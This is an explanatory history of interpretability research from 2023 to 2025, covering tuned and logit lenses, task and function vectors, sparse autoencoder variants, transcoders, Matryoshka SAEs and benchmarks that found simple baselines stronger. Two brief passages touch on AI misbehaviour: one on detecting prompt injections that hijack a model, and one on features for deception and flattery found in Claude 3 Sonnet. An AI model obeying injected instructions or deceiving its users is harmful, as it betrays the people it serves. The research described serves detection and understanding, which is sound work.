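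Their main application is less convincing. They used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but an existing single-layer method did at least as well on all but one of the nine.

Both papers support the view that middle layers use different coordinates from the last layer, and that a linear map can correct for much of the difference. The tuned lens work also shows that such a map depends on information the model itself uses, which *Jump to Conclusions* does not show. Only *Jump to Conclusions* shows that the map can save computation. When a 24-layer GPT-2 is stopped as soon as its prediction looks confident, and 95% agreement with the full model is acceptable, the map saves 3.3 layers on average, compared with 1.4 for reading the layers directly.

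Yom Din and colleagues left open which of the two maps was more accurate. A successor, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), kept their regression target but replaced the full matrix with the product of two thin matrices that together have 2% as many entries.

### Independence of the March papers

Belrose and colleagues released their paper on 14 March 2023. arXiv numbers submissions in order, and *Jump to Conclusions* is about 1,300 places later, so it was submitted at most a few days afterward. Each team describes the other's work as simultaneous or concurrent, but only in later versions of the papers, so these descriptions don't show what either team knew in March.

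The papers have no authors in common, and each team released its own code. Belrose and colleagues thank nostalgebraist for discussions that led to their paper. Yom Din and colleagues thank Tal Schuster, who had worked on stopping models early to save computation. According to the documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* code, Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman first had the idea at EleutherAI. Another co-author, Danny Halawi, had already used the logit lens to study how models process false examples, but had not found it useful on BLOOM or GPT-Neo. The Jerusalem group came to the idea through Mor Geva, whose earlier papers had translated the internal parts of transformers into tokens.

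This pair looks more independent than the sparse autoencoder papers when judged by contact, people and code, but not by common sources. Both teams cite Geva's work and Schuster's, and both set out to fix the same well-known shortcut. Linear maps are also the first thing most researchers would try. It is a coincidence that the two teams finished in the same week, but it would have been more surprising if nobody had trained such a map by the end of 2023.

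### Two ways to extract a task

The October papers are about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, happy →", a capable model continues with "sad", even without an instruction to name antonyms.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model first works out the task and then applies it. They extracted what they called a task vector, θ, as follows:

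1. Write a prompt with several antonym pairs and a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".
2. Run the model and record the activation at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Run the model on "happy →" alone, with no examples.
4. At layer L, replace the arrow's activation with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query ensures that θ can't contain the answer to the real query. Later layers can still read the real query, "happy", from its position in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on a separate set of examples.

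Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from a similar observation. When they averaged the activations at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt without examples, GPT-J named the right antonym 24% of the time. They then looked for the attention heads responsible:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
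2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show any task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
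6. Add the vector to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model.

Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J. They used the same 10 for every task, so only the averages in step 5 differ between tasks such as antonyms and French translation.

### How well the vectors work

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J families. Their procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, the models reached 10–20% accuracy.

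Todd and colleagues used more than 40 tasks and five models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. The figures below are averages over six tasks, including antonyms. They cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so 100% would mean the vector worked as well as the examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
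|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

In the same test on GPT-J, adding the simple average of activations gave only 9.5% without examples. Todd and colleagues call the task vector a "cousin" of their own and compare it to that average. The low score may not apply to the task vector, however, because the procedures differ in ways that could easily matter. Hendel and colleagues replaced the old activation instead of adding to it, picked the best layer for each model, and used tasks with single-token answers. Neither team ran the other's full method, and GPT-J is the only model both used.

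In both papers, a single vector from the early or middle layers could replace a list of examples on simple tasks. Hendel and colleagues have the better evidence that the model relies on such a vector even when the prompt contains examples. They gave LLaMA examples of one task while inserting the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it did the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

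Only Todd and colleagues traced the information to particular heads and showed that the vector works in ordinary prose. They gave GPT-J sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", replacing x with a different word each time. The antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 0.3% to 68%.

They also found that some vectors can be combined by arithmetic. They built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list from the vectors for copying the first word, copying the last word, and naming the capital of the first country. It gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for the model given ten examples. The same method failed for antonyms, where it was right 7% of the time.

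Both teams used the logit lens to read their vectors as tokens. Hendel and colleagues' vector for translating French into English gave tokens that included "English", and Todd and colleagues' antonym vector gave "negate" and "wrong". Todd and colleagues also found that such tokens hint at what a vector does but don't fully account for it. When they replaced the antonym vector with one built to match its 100 highest-scoring tokens, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%. A vector built to match its scores across the whole vocabulary reached only 40%.

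### Independence of the October papers

Todd's team was at Northeastern University. Hendel and Globerson were at Tel Aviv University, Geva was at Google DeepMind, and Globerson also had a post at Google. The two papers share no authors or code, and neither team thanks a member of the other. In their revised text, Todd and colleagues say that Hendel's team made its observation independently. Hendel and colleagues name a paper by Merullo and others as concurrent but don't mention Todd's work, which suggests that they hadn't heard of it. Their paper appeared at a conference that December, and since conference review takes months, they had probably submitted a version before October.

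Other researchers have accepted this account. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits the two teams with independent discoveries. Other papers cite the two teams together, the pattern Bikard's citation method is designed to detect, and add a third group. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) also lists in-context vectors, by Liu and colleagues, as concurrent work. Including Merullo's paper, four groups were working on closely related ideas in 2023.

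So many groups could reach the idea because the research and models it relied on had just become available. Researchers had been debating since 2022 whether in-context learning resembles ordinary training inside the model. Both teams cite that debate, along with a 2023 method that adds "task vectors" to a model's weights. Hendel and colleagues took the name from that method. Companies and non-profits had also released models large enough to learn from examples, and outside researchers needed the model files to record or replace activations. Work on activation steering had shown that adding one vector could change what a model does.

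Some of the researchers also had ties to the earlier cases. David Bau, the last author of the function vectors paper, had co-written the Othello study with Li and Wattenberg, who later developed a steering method at Harvard. Geva is an author of both *Jump to Conclusions* and the task vectors paper. These links show how small the field was, but they run between cases rather than within a pair, so they don't show that either October team knew of the other's work.

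The case for independence is stronger for the October pair than for any other pair in 2023. The teams started with different questions and found the same object by different methods. One team split the model's computation at a chosen layer, while the other searched for the attention heads that carry the task. An error in one method would be unlikely to recur in the other.

### Is one vector enough?

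Hendel and colleagues warned that harder tasks might need more than a single vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a test in which a vector has formed if inserting it gives performance close to that achieved with examples and better than that achieved without them. The function vectors in GPT-J clearly meet the second condition, but it is doubtful that 57.5% is close enough to meet the first. Those in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 more plausibly meet it.

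*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that combining activations from several layers and several arrows improves on a single vector, so a vector from one arrow at one layer must miss something. It also conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

Such a sum could lose information that the separate examples provide together. For instance, if the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), where the second number is the answer to the first, y = 2x is the only straight line that fits both. Their average, (2, 4), fits y = 2x but also y = x + 2. If the conjecture is right, a vector should do well on tasks that one good example would identify, such as naming antonyms, and worse on tasks that need several examples to tell apart.

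## 2024: three laboratories and outside researchers improve sparse autoencoders

By early 2024, many researchers training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had run into the same defect in the L1 penalty, which keeps most of an SAE's coefficients at zero but also makes the remaining ones too small. Wright and Sharkey drew attention to this in 2024 and called it feature suppression. Other researchers call it shrinkage, a term borrowed from statisticians, who had known since the 1990s that L1 penalties cause it. Between April and July, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and an outside researcher, Glen Taggart, published four remedies, three of which use nearly the same function. In the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI each trained SAEs with millions of features on a commercial model.

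### Shrinkage

A reader of Conjecture's 2022 report had illustrated the problem with a one-feature SAE that has to reconstruct the number 2. With a penalty of 0.1, its loss is

(2 − c)² + 0.1c

and the minimum is at c = 1.95. More generally, a feature of size x gets the coefficient x − λ/2, or zero if x is smaller than λ/2. Every active feature loses the same 0.05 in this example, which is 2.5% of a feature of size 2 but 25% of a feature of size 0.2.

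A smaller penalty would shrink the coefficients less, but it would also let in more features that aren't present. Suppose the encoder gives four features the values 2, 0.6, 0.3 and −1, and the 0.3 comes only from overlap with another feature. A ReLU removes the −1 but not the 0.3. The SAE can remove both by lowering its bias by 0.5, but this also shrinks the coefficients of the two real features to 1.5 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the SAE would instead set every value below 0.5 to zero and leave the rest unchanged, so the coefficients would be 2, 0.6, 0 and 0.

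### Four remedies

Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, posted such a rule on the Alignment Forum on 23 April:

ProLU(m, b) = m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, otherwise 0

Here m is the encoder's value for a feature and b is a learned number. With b = −0.5, the function passes any m above 0.5 unchanged. A tiny change in b usually doesn't change the output, so training has no gradient for b, and Taggart tried two artificial gradients.

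Google DeepMind's gated SAE appeared on the same forum two days later. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that an encoder has two jobs: detecting which features are present and estimating how large they are. The penalty is necessary for detection but harmful for estimation, so they separated the two:

f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + b_mag)

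The bracket equals 1 for each feature whose gate is open and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The penalty applies only to the gates. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient either, so the team penalised the gate's value before the step and added a loss term that makes those values reconstruct the activation too. The team kept that term from changing the dictionary. Results got worse when they let it, which supports their view that the penalty should affect as little of the SAE as possible.

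OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived a method that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

c = TopK(W(x − b)), L = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the example, k = 2 gives the right answer, but k = 3 would keep the 0.3 as well. The researcher sets the number of active features directly, without searching for a suitable λ. But every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text, and Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal.

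In July, DeepMind returned with a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature a learned threshold θ and penalised the number of active features instead of their sizes:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

With one feature of size z, keeping it adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds z². The SAE should therefore keep any feature larger than √λ, about 0.32 for a penalty of 0.1, and shrinking the feature would not reduce the penalty. Researchers had avoided penalizing the count of active features in earlier SAEs because a count changes in whole steps. The DeepMind team instead used the average loss over many activations, which changes smoothly as the threshold θ moves because some values always lie just above or below it. During training, they estimated which way to move θ using only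 the values in a narrow window around it. The threshold goes up if dropping those features would raise the reconstruction error by less than λ on average, and down otherwise. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

| Method | Date in 2024 | Values it keeps | What limits the number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProLU | 23 April | those above a learned threshold | L1 penalty |
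| Gated | 25 April (forum post) | those whose gate is open | L1 penalty on the gates only |
| TopK | 6 June | the k largest | the choice of k |
| JumpReLU | July | those above a learned threshold | penalty on the count |

### One function, several names

ProLU with a negative b is the same function as JumpReLU with θ = −b. The gated SAE looks different, but to save parameters the DeepMind team made its two halves share their directions, so that each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a positive number e^r. If w is the row of W_gate for some feature, and we leave out the shift b, its gate opens when w·x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying by e^r and rearranging gives

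e^r w·x + b_mag > b_mag − e^r b_gate

The left side is the feature's estimated size before the ReLU, and the right side is a constant. A gated SAE with shared directions therefore also keeps values above a threshold.

In April, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out the equivalence to JumpReLU, which Erichson and others had named in 2019. They described Taggart's work as parallel to theirs, with a similar architecture but a different loss, and thanked him because his result gave them more confidence in their own. Gao and colleagues treated ProLU, JumpReLU and an older function called TRec as the same function. Taggart had noted in *ProLU* that TRec was very similar and about ten years old. The function therefore had at least three names before DeepMind built an SAE around it in July, and it counts as a multiple in Merton's broader sense, which includes cases where someone unknowingly repeats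 a discovery years later.

Other researchers were also considering thresholds. In its March 2024 notes, Anthropic passed on a remark by outside theorists that dictionary learning might benefit from a function that rounds interference down to zero. An OpenAI researcher, writing as wuthejeff, commented on Taggart's post that OpenAI had been working on very similar things "concurrently" but had taken a slightly different route. Taggart replied that DeepMind had done something similar too.

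These exchanges suggest that the three groups arrived at thresholds separately and then learned of each other's work. DeepMind could not have trained SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters in the two days after Taggart's post. But the gated paper has since been revised, so its thanks to Taggart don't show when the team first heard of his work. There was plenty of contact by June, when Gao and colleagues thanked Taggart, Neel Nanda of DeepMind and several Anthropic researchers for discussions, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for comments on a draft.

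### Which remedy worked best?

The gated SAE needed about half as many active features as an ordinary SAE to reconstruct activations equally well. Training it takes up to 50% more computation, so the DeepMind team compared it with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more features. The team also asked raters to judge 342 features without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, features from gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the team claimed only that these features were at least comparable to those from ordinary SAEs.

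Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs and ProLU, and about as well as gated SAEs. It beat all three when the researchers put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 small and measured how well the model predicted text. DeepMind's July comparison used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and SAEs with about 131,000 features. JumpReLU beat the gated SAE at every level of sparsity, and equalled or slightly beat TopK. Each laboratory's newest method thus came first in its own tests, but DeepMind called JumpReLU only a "mild improvement" on existing methods.

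Five raters judged 405 features from JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs and found them similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary. Anthropic researchers had noticed the same problem with TopK in June, when they compared TopK and gated SAEs with their own.

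Both laboratories separately tested whether shrinkage had been the main problem, and got similar results. DeepMind took a trained ordinary SAE, froze its directions and trained only a new scale and shift for each feature's size. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement. OpenAI kept the set of active features fixed and recalculated their sizes to fit the activation as well as possible. The sizes rose on average in ordinary SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, as expected if only ordinary SAEs had shrinkage. The correction closed only part of the performance gap between the two.

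Most of the gain must therefore have come from choosing better directions or better sets of active features. The L1 penalty had harmed the dictionary as well as the coefficients. A single laboratory's result might have depended on its own training code, so the second test is more useful than another new activation function would have been.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The SAEs of 2023 were trained on small models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The paper came out on 21 May, and OpenAI published its work applying SAEs to GPT-4 on 6 June.

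| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Part studied | residual stream, halfway through | residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Dictionary sizes | about 1, 4 and 34 million | up to 16 million |
| Type of SAE | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK |
| Dead features in the largest dictionary | 65% | 7% |
| Reported accuracy | at least 65% of the variance in the activations | language-modelling loss equal to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

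Anthropic's dictionary was twice the size of OpenAI's, but about 12 million of its features ever became active, compared with roughly 15 million of OpenAI's. Gao and colleagues credited two changes for OpenAI's smaller share of dead features. They initialized each feature's encoder and dictionary directions to be the same, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

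The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't be used to tell which SAE was more faithful. For example, OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2% on the scale researchers had used until then, on which deleting the activations scores zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on that scale, because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly. By another measure, the same SAE reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

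Anthropic concentrated on what the features meant. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. Others responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. To check four features chosen for their clear meanings, the team had another Claude model rate how well about 1,000 passages for each feature matched a written description of it. The team also found features for deception, flattery and security flaws in computer code, but warned that finding a feature for lying doesn't show that a model lies.

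Gao and colleagues at OpenAI concentrated on method. They measured how error fell as they added features and computation, and proposed new ways to compare dictionaries. For one of these, they collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and checked whether any single feature could do each task. They also criticised the automated interpretability test that OpenAI had introduced in 2023 and both of that year's SAE papers had used. The test favours explanations that cover a feature's activity and penalises overly broad ones too little. For example, one feature was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored highly. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

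Anthropic published example texts for many features but withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots. OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for features from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Outside researchers could therefore use OpenAI's method on their own models, but could only look at examples of GPT-4's features.

### Did Anthropic's paper prompt OpenAI's?

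Willison (2024), in his blog entry *6th June 2024*, immediately called OpenAI's announcement "a similar result" to the one Anthropic had announced a few weeks before. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) doesn't mention Anthropic, and says of past work only that it had not been shown to scale well.

Gao and colleagues cited Anthropic's paper, quoting its count of working features and adopting its definition of a dead feature as one that hasn't been active in 10 million tokens. So they revised their text after that paper appeared on 21 May. Their experiments must have been largely complete by then, since they included a training run of 40 billion tokens on GPT-4 and many smaller runs to measure scaling. They had also begun writing, because their bibliography lists 21 May as the access date for one web source.

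Neither company's documents show that one publication prompted the other. Anthropic's paper could have hastened OpenAI's announcement by a few days or weeks, but other events could also have affected the date. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of the OpenAI paper's nine authors, had led the team responsible for the work and left the company in the month before the paper appeared. The two projects drew on some of the same earlier work, including the 2023 papers and Anthropic's April 2024 study of how SAEs scale.

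### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from one set of features to the next. In between there may be an MLP with thousands of neurons, each of which responds differently to different inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with a small change to the SAE's loss. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and tries to produce the MLP's output:

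L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_J)

It has the same encoder, dictionary and penalty as an ordinary SAE, but it imitates a computation instead of reproducing its input. If a transcoder replaces each MLP, the direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is

cᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where cᵢ is the earlier feature's coefficient, dᵢ its dictionary direction and eⱼ the later feature's encoder direction. If the dot product is 0.5, a coefficient of 3 adds 1.5 to the later feature's value before the ReLU. The coefficient changes with every input, but the 0.5 never does, so researchers can compute it from the weights alone. They can do the same with the embeddings of individual tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it detects mostly Polish surnames.

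Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable in a blind test on Pythia-410M. Transcoders were about as sparse and accurate as SAEs, or more so, across models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Dunefsky and colleagues wrote that Templeton and others at Anthropic, and separately Li and others, had "proposed, but not explored" the idea. Anthropic had published it in a short note, and researchers elsewhere then developed it, tested it and found a use for it, so this was not a simultaneous discovery. Conjecture had hoped for this kind of division of labour when it published its unfinished SAE report in 2022.

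### Matryoshka SAEs

In December 2024, Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* proposed the same change under the same name. The change was intended to stop large dictionaries from breaking general features into specific ones.

In a simple example, p and q are perpendicular directions of length one, where p represents animals and q represents whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A text about cats produces the activation p, and a text about dogs produces p + q. A dictionary containing p and q represents dogs with two coefficients that total 2. If the second entry points along p + q instead, one coefficient of 1.41 is enough. The penalty favours this arrangement, but the animal feature is then inactive for dogs, which makes its label misleading. Researchers call this feature absorption.

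A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first few entries of the dictionary, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

L = Σ_m ‖x − (c₁d₁ + … + c_m d_m)‖² + sparsity penalty

where m runs over the sizes of the groups. Suppose the smallest group contains only the animal feature. On a text about dogs, this group leaves an error of 2 if the feature is silent but only 1 if it is active with strength 1. Silence saves 0.59λ in the penalty, so for any λ below about 1.7 the animal feature does better to stay active. The general features end up at the front of the dictionary and the specific ones behind them.

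Both projects took their shared name from Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method that trains a network so that the first part of each list of numbers it produces is useful by itself. The TopK work was a further precedent. Gao and colleagues had found that a TopK SAE works badly when researchers use more active features than it was trained with, and fixed this by adding together the losses for k and 4k features. Their groups were also nested, but by how active each feature was on a given token, whereas a Matryoshka SAE uses a fixed order. Gao and colleagues had thanked both Nabeshima and Nanda for discussions.

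The two Matryoshka projects therefore had common sources and overlapping circles of colleagues, which is enough to explain why both tried the same idea without either copying the other.

### What a common benchmark found

Until the end of 2024, most comparisons between SAEs measured how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of the main types and added tests of other qualities, such as how well features separate different concepts and whether researchers can use the features to remove specific knowledge from a model.

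Better scores on reconstruction and sparsity didn't reliably lead to better scores on the practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than the best alternatives but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. Nanda was an author of both the benchmark and one of the Matryoshka papers, so confirmation from an unconnected group would be useful. But the result is consistent with how Matryoshka SAEs work, since the smaller groups force them to give up some accuracy in exchange for general features that stay active.

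Even these tests may not identify the best dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korznikov and others found that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If so, a narrow lead for TopK or JumpReLU on such an evaluation is weak evidence that its dictionary is better.

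### How much of the work was duplicated?

ProLU, the gated SAE and JumpReLU can compute almost all the same functions. But Gao and colleagues found that ProLU reconstructed activations less well than the gated SAE. Most of the difference must come from the training method, since each team had devised its own. The teams also adopted each other's improvements. By July, DeepMind had stopped features from dying in some of its gated SAEs by using Anthropic's version of the L1 penalty, and was using OpenAI's remedy for dead features in its TopK SAEs.

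The refinements after April were closer to duplication, because several groups were making small improvements on the same two measures, which SAEBench later found to be a poor guide to usefulness. Such gains can also be short-lived. Anthropic reported in its March notes that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped after it fixed bugs and made other changes to its training.

The studies of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 overlapped mainly in showing that SAEs work on large models. Neither company gave outsiders access to its model's internals, so a second demonstration was the only available check that the first didn't depend on something peculiar to Claude. The Matryoshka papers are the clearest case of two groups doing the same work, but the variant they describe was also the only one from 2024 that stood out on the later benchmark.

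## January to March 2025: several groups find simple baselines stronger

Most tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 compared one SAE with another. From January to March 2025, five pieces of work used other baselines: a simpler method for the same task, an SAE trained from a different starting point, or an SAE trained on a network that had learned nothing. The results were bad for SAEs each time. Three of the papers reached arXiv in late January, within about 1,100 submissions of each other and so probably within two or three days. A fourth followed in February, and Google DeepMind published the fifth in March.

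### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford, tested two things that researchers hoped SAEs would do well: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 models, and took 500 concepts per layer from the feature labels on the website Neuronpedia. For each concept they prepared 144 example answers, half of which GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept.

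They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero scores 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the question was.

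| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own steering method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

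The figures are averages over two layers in each of two models. Even at its best, an SAE detected concepts about as well as a classifier that only counted words.

The automatic labels caused part of the problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these labels tended to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they chose features using the training examples instead of the labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve at all.

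Steering vectors did nearly as badly. Vectors computed as a difference of averages, as in Contrastive Activation Addition, steered better than SAE features but far worse than prompts. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Two teams had noticed this in 2023, and AxBench confirmed it across hundreds of concepts.

### The same data, different features

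In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI asked whether an SAE would find the same features if they trained it twice. They kept the language model, the text and its order the same, and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the SAE's starting weights.

The features in a dictionary come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first matched the features of the two dictionaries. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the dictionary directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

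Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these "orphans" had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the second SAE was unrelated.

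Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found the ReLU design more stable than TopK, even at the same sparsity. OpenAI's switch to TopK in 2024 had improved reconstruction but apparently made the features less reproducible.

This is a problem for the claim that an SAE finds the model's own features, because both SAEs describe the same model. If only one of them finds a feature, that feature depends partly on the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of features the two SAEs had in common fell as dictionaries grew. We would expect the opposite if, as a defender could answer, the model has more features than a dictionary can hold and each SAE finds a different selection of real ones. For example, if there were 100,000 features,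 all equally easy to find, two dictionaries of 32,768 would share about a third of their entries, and two of twice that size would share about two thirds.

Feature splitting is a more likely explanation, since a general feature may split in many equally good ways. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Anthropic's researchers had hoped for such a list in 2022.

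### High scores on an untrained network

Researchers often judge SAEs with versions of OpenAI's 2023 test, which scores a language model's descriptions of the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran such a test at the University of Bristol on networks whose weights were random. They trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

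- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so that "lion" never had the same embedding twice

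In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained one. The control scored close to chance, so the test can detect when features are meaningless. The random networks' features evidently have some meaning, but they can't reflect anything learned in training.

The features that SAEs find in random networks probably reflect the text. A random network still receives the same embedding every time "lion" occurs, and its layers carry that information forward in scrambled form. An SAE can therefore recover a feature that is active only on "lion", which is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was mostly lower and did not increase in this way.

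The SAEs did find something different in a trained model, but the average score didn't reflect this. An average of 0.8, for example, can come from features for abstract ideas or from features for single words. Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of its one-layer model, and the scores did differ between the trained and shuffled versions. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of the smallest models, but the gap was narrower in larger ones. The two results are therefore compatible, but the 2023 check gives less reassurance about large models.

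### Two tests of probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAEs should improve probes. If an SAE has already separated the activations into meaningful features, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer training examples and be more robust to misleading ones than a probe that uses the raw activations.

The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. Their baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. To simulate someone choosing a tool, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and recorded its result on separate test data. They did this first without SAE probes among the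 options and then with them.

This design avoids the easy mistake of choosing a probe by its test score. If two equally good probes happen to score 0.89 and 0.91 on the test data, a researcher who chooses this way will report 0.91, and adding the second probe will look like an improvement.

When data was plentiful, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average result. SAEs also had no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong, or test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but it wasn't active on the French translation, where its AUROC fell to 0.64.

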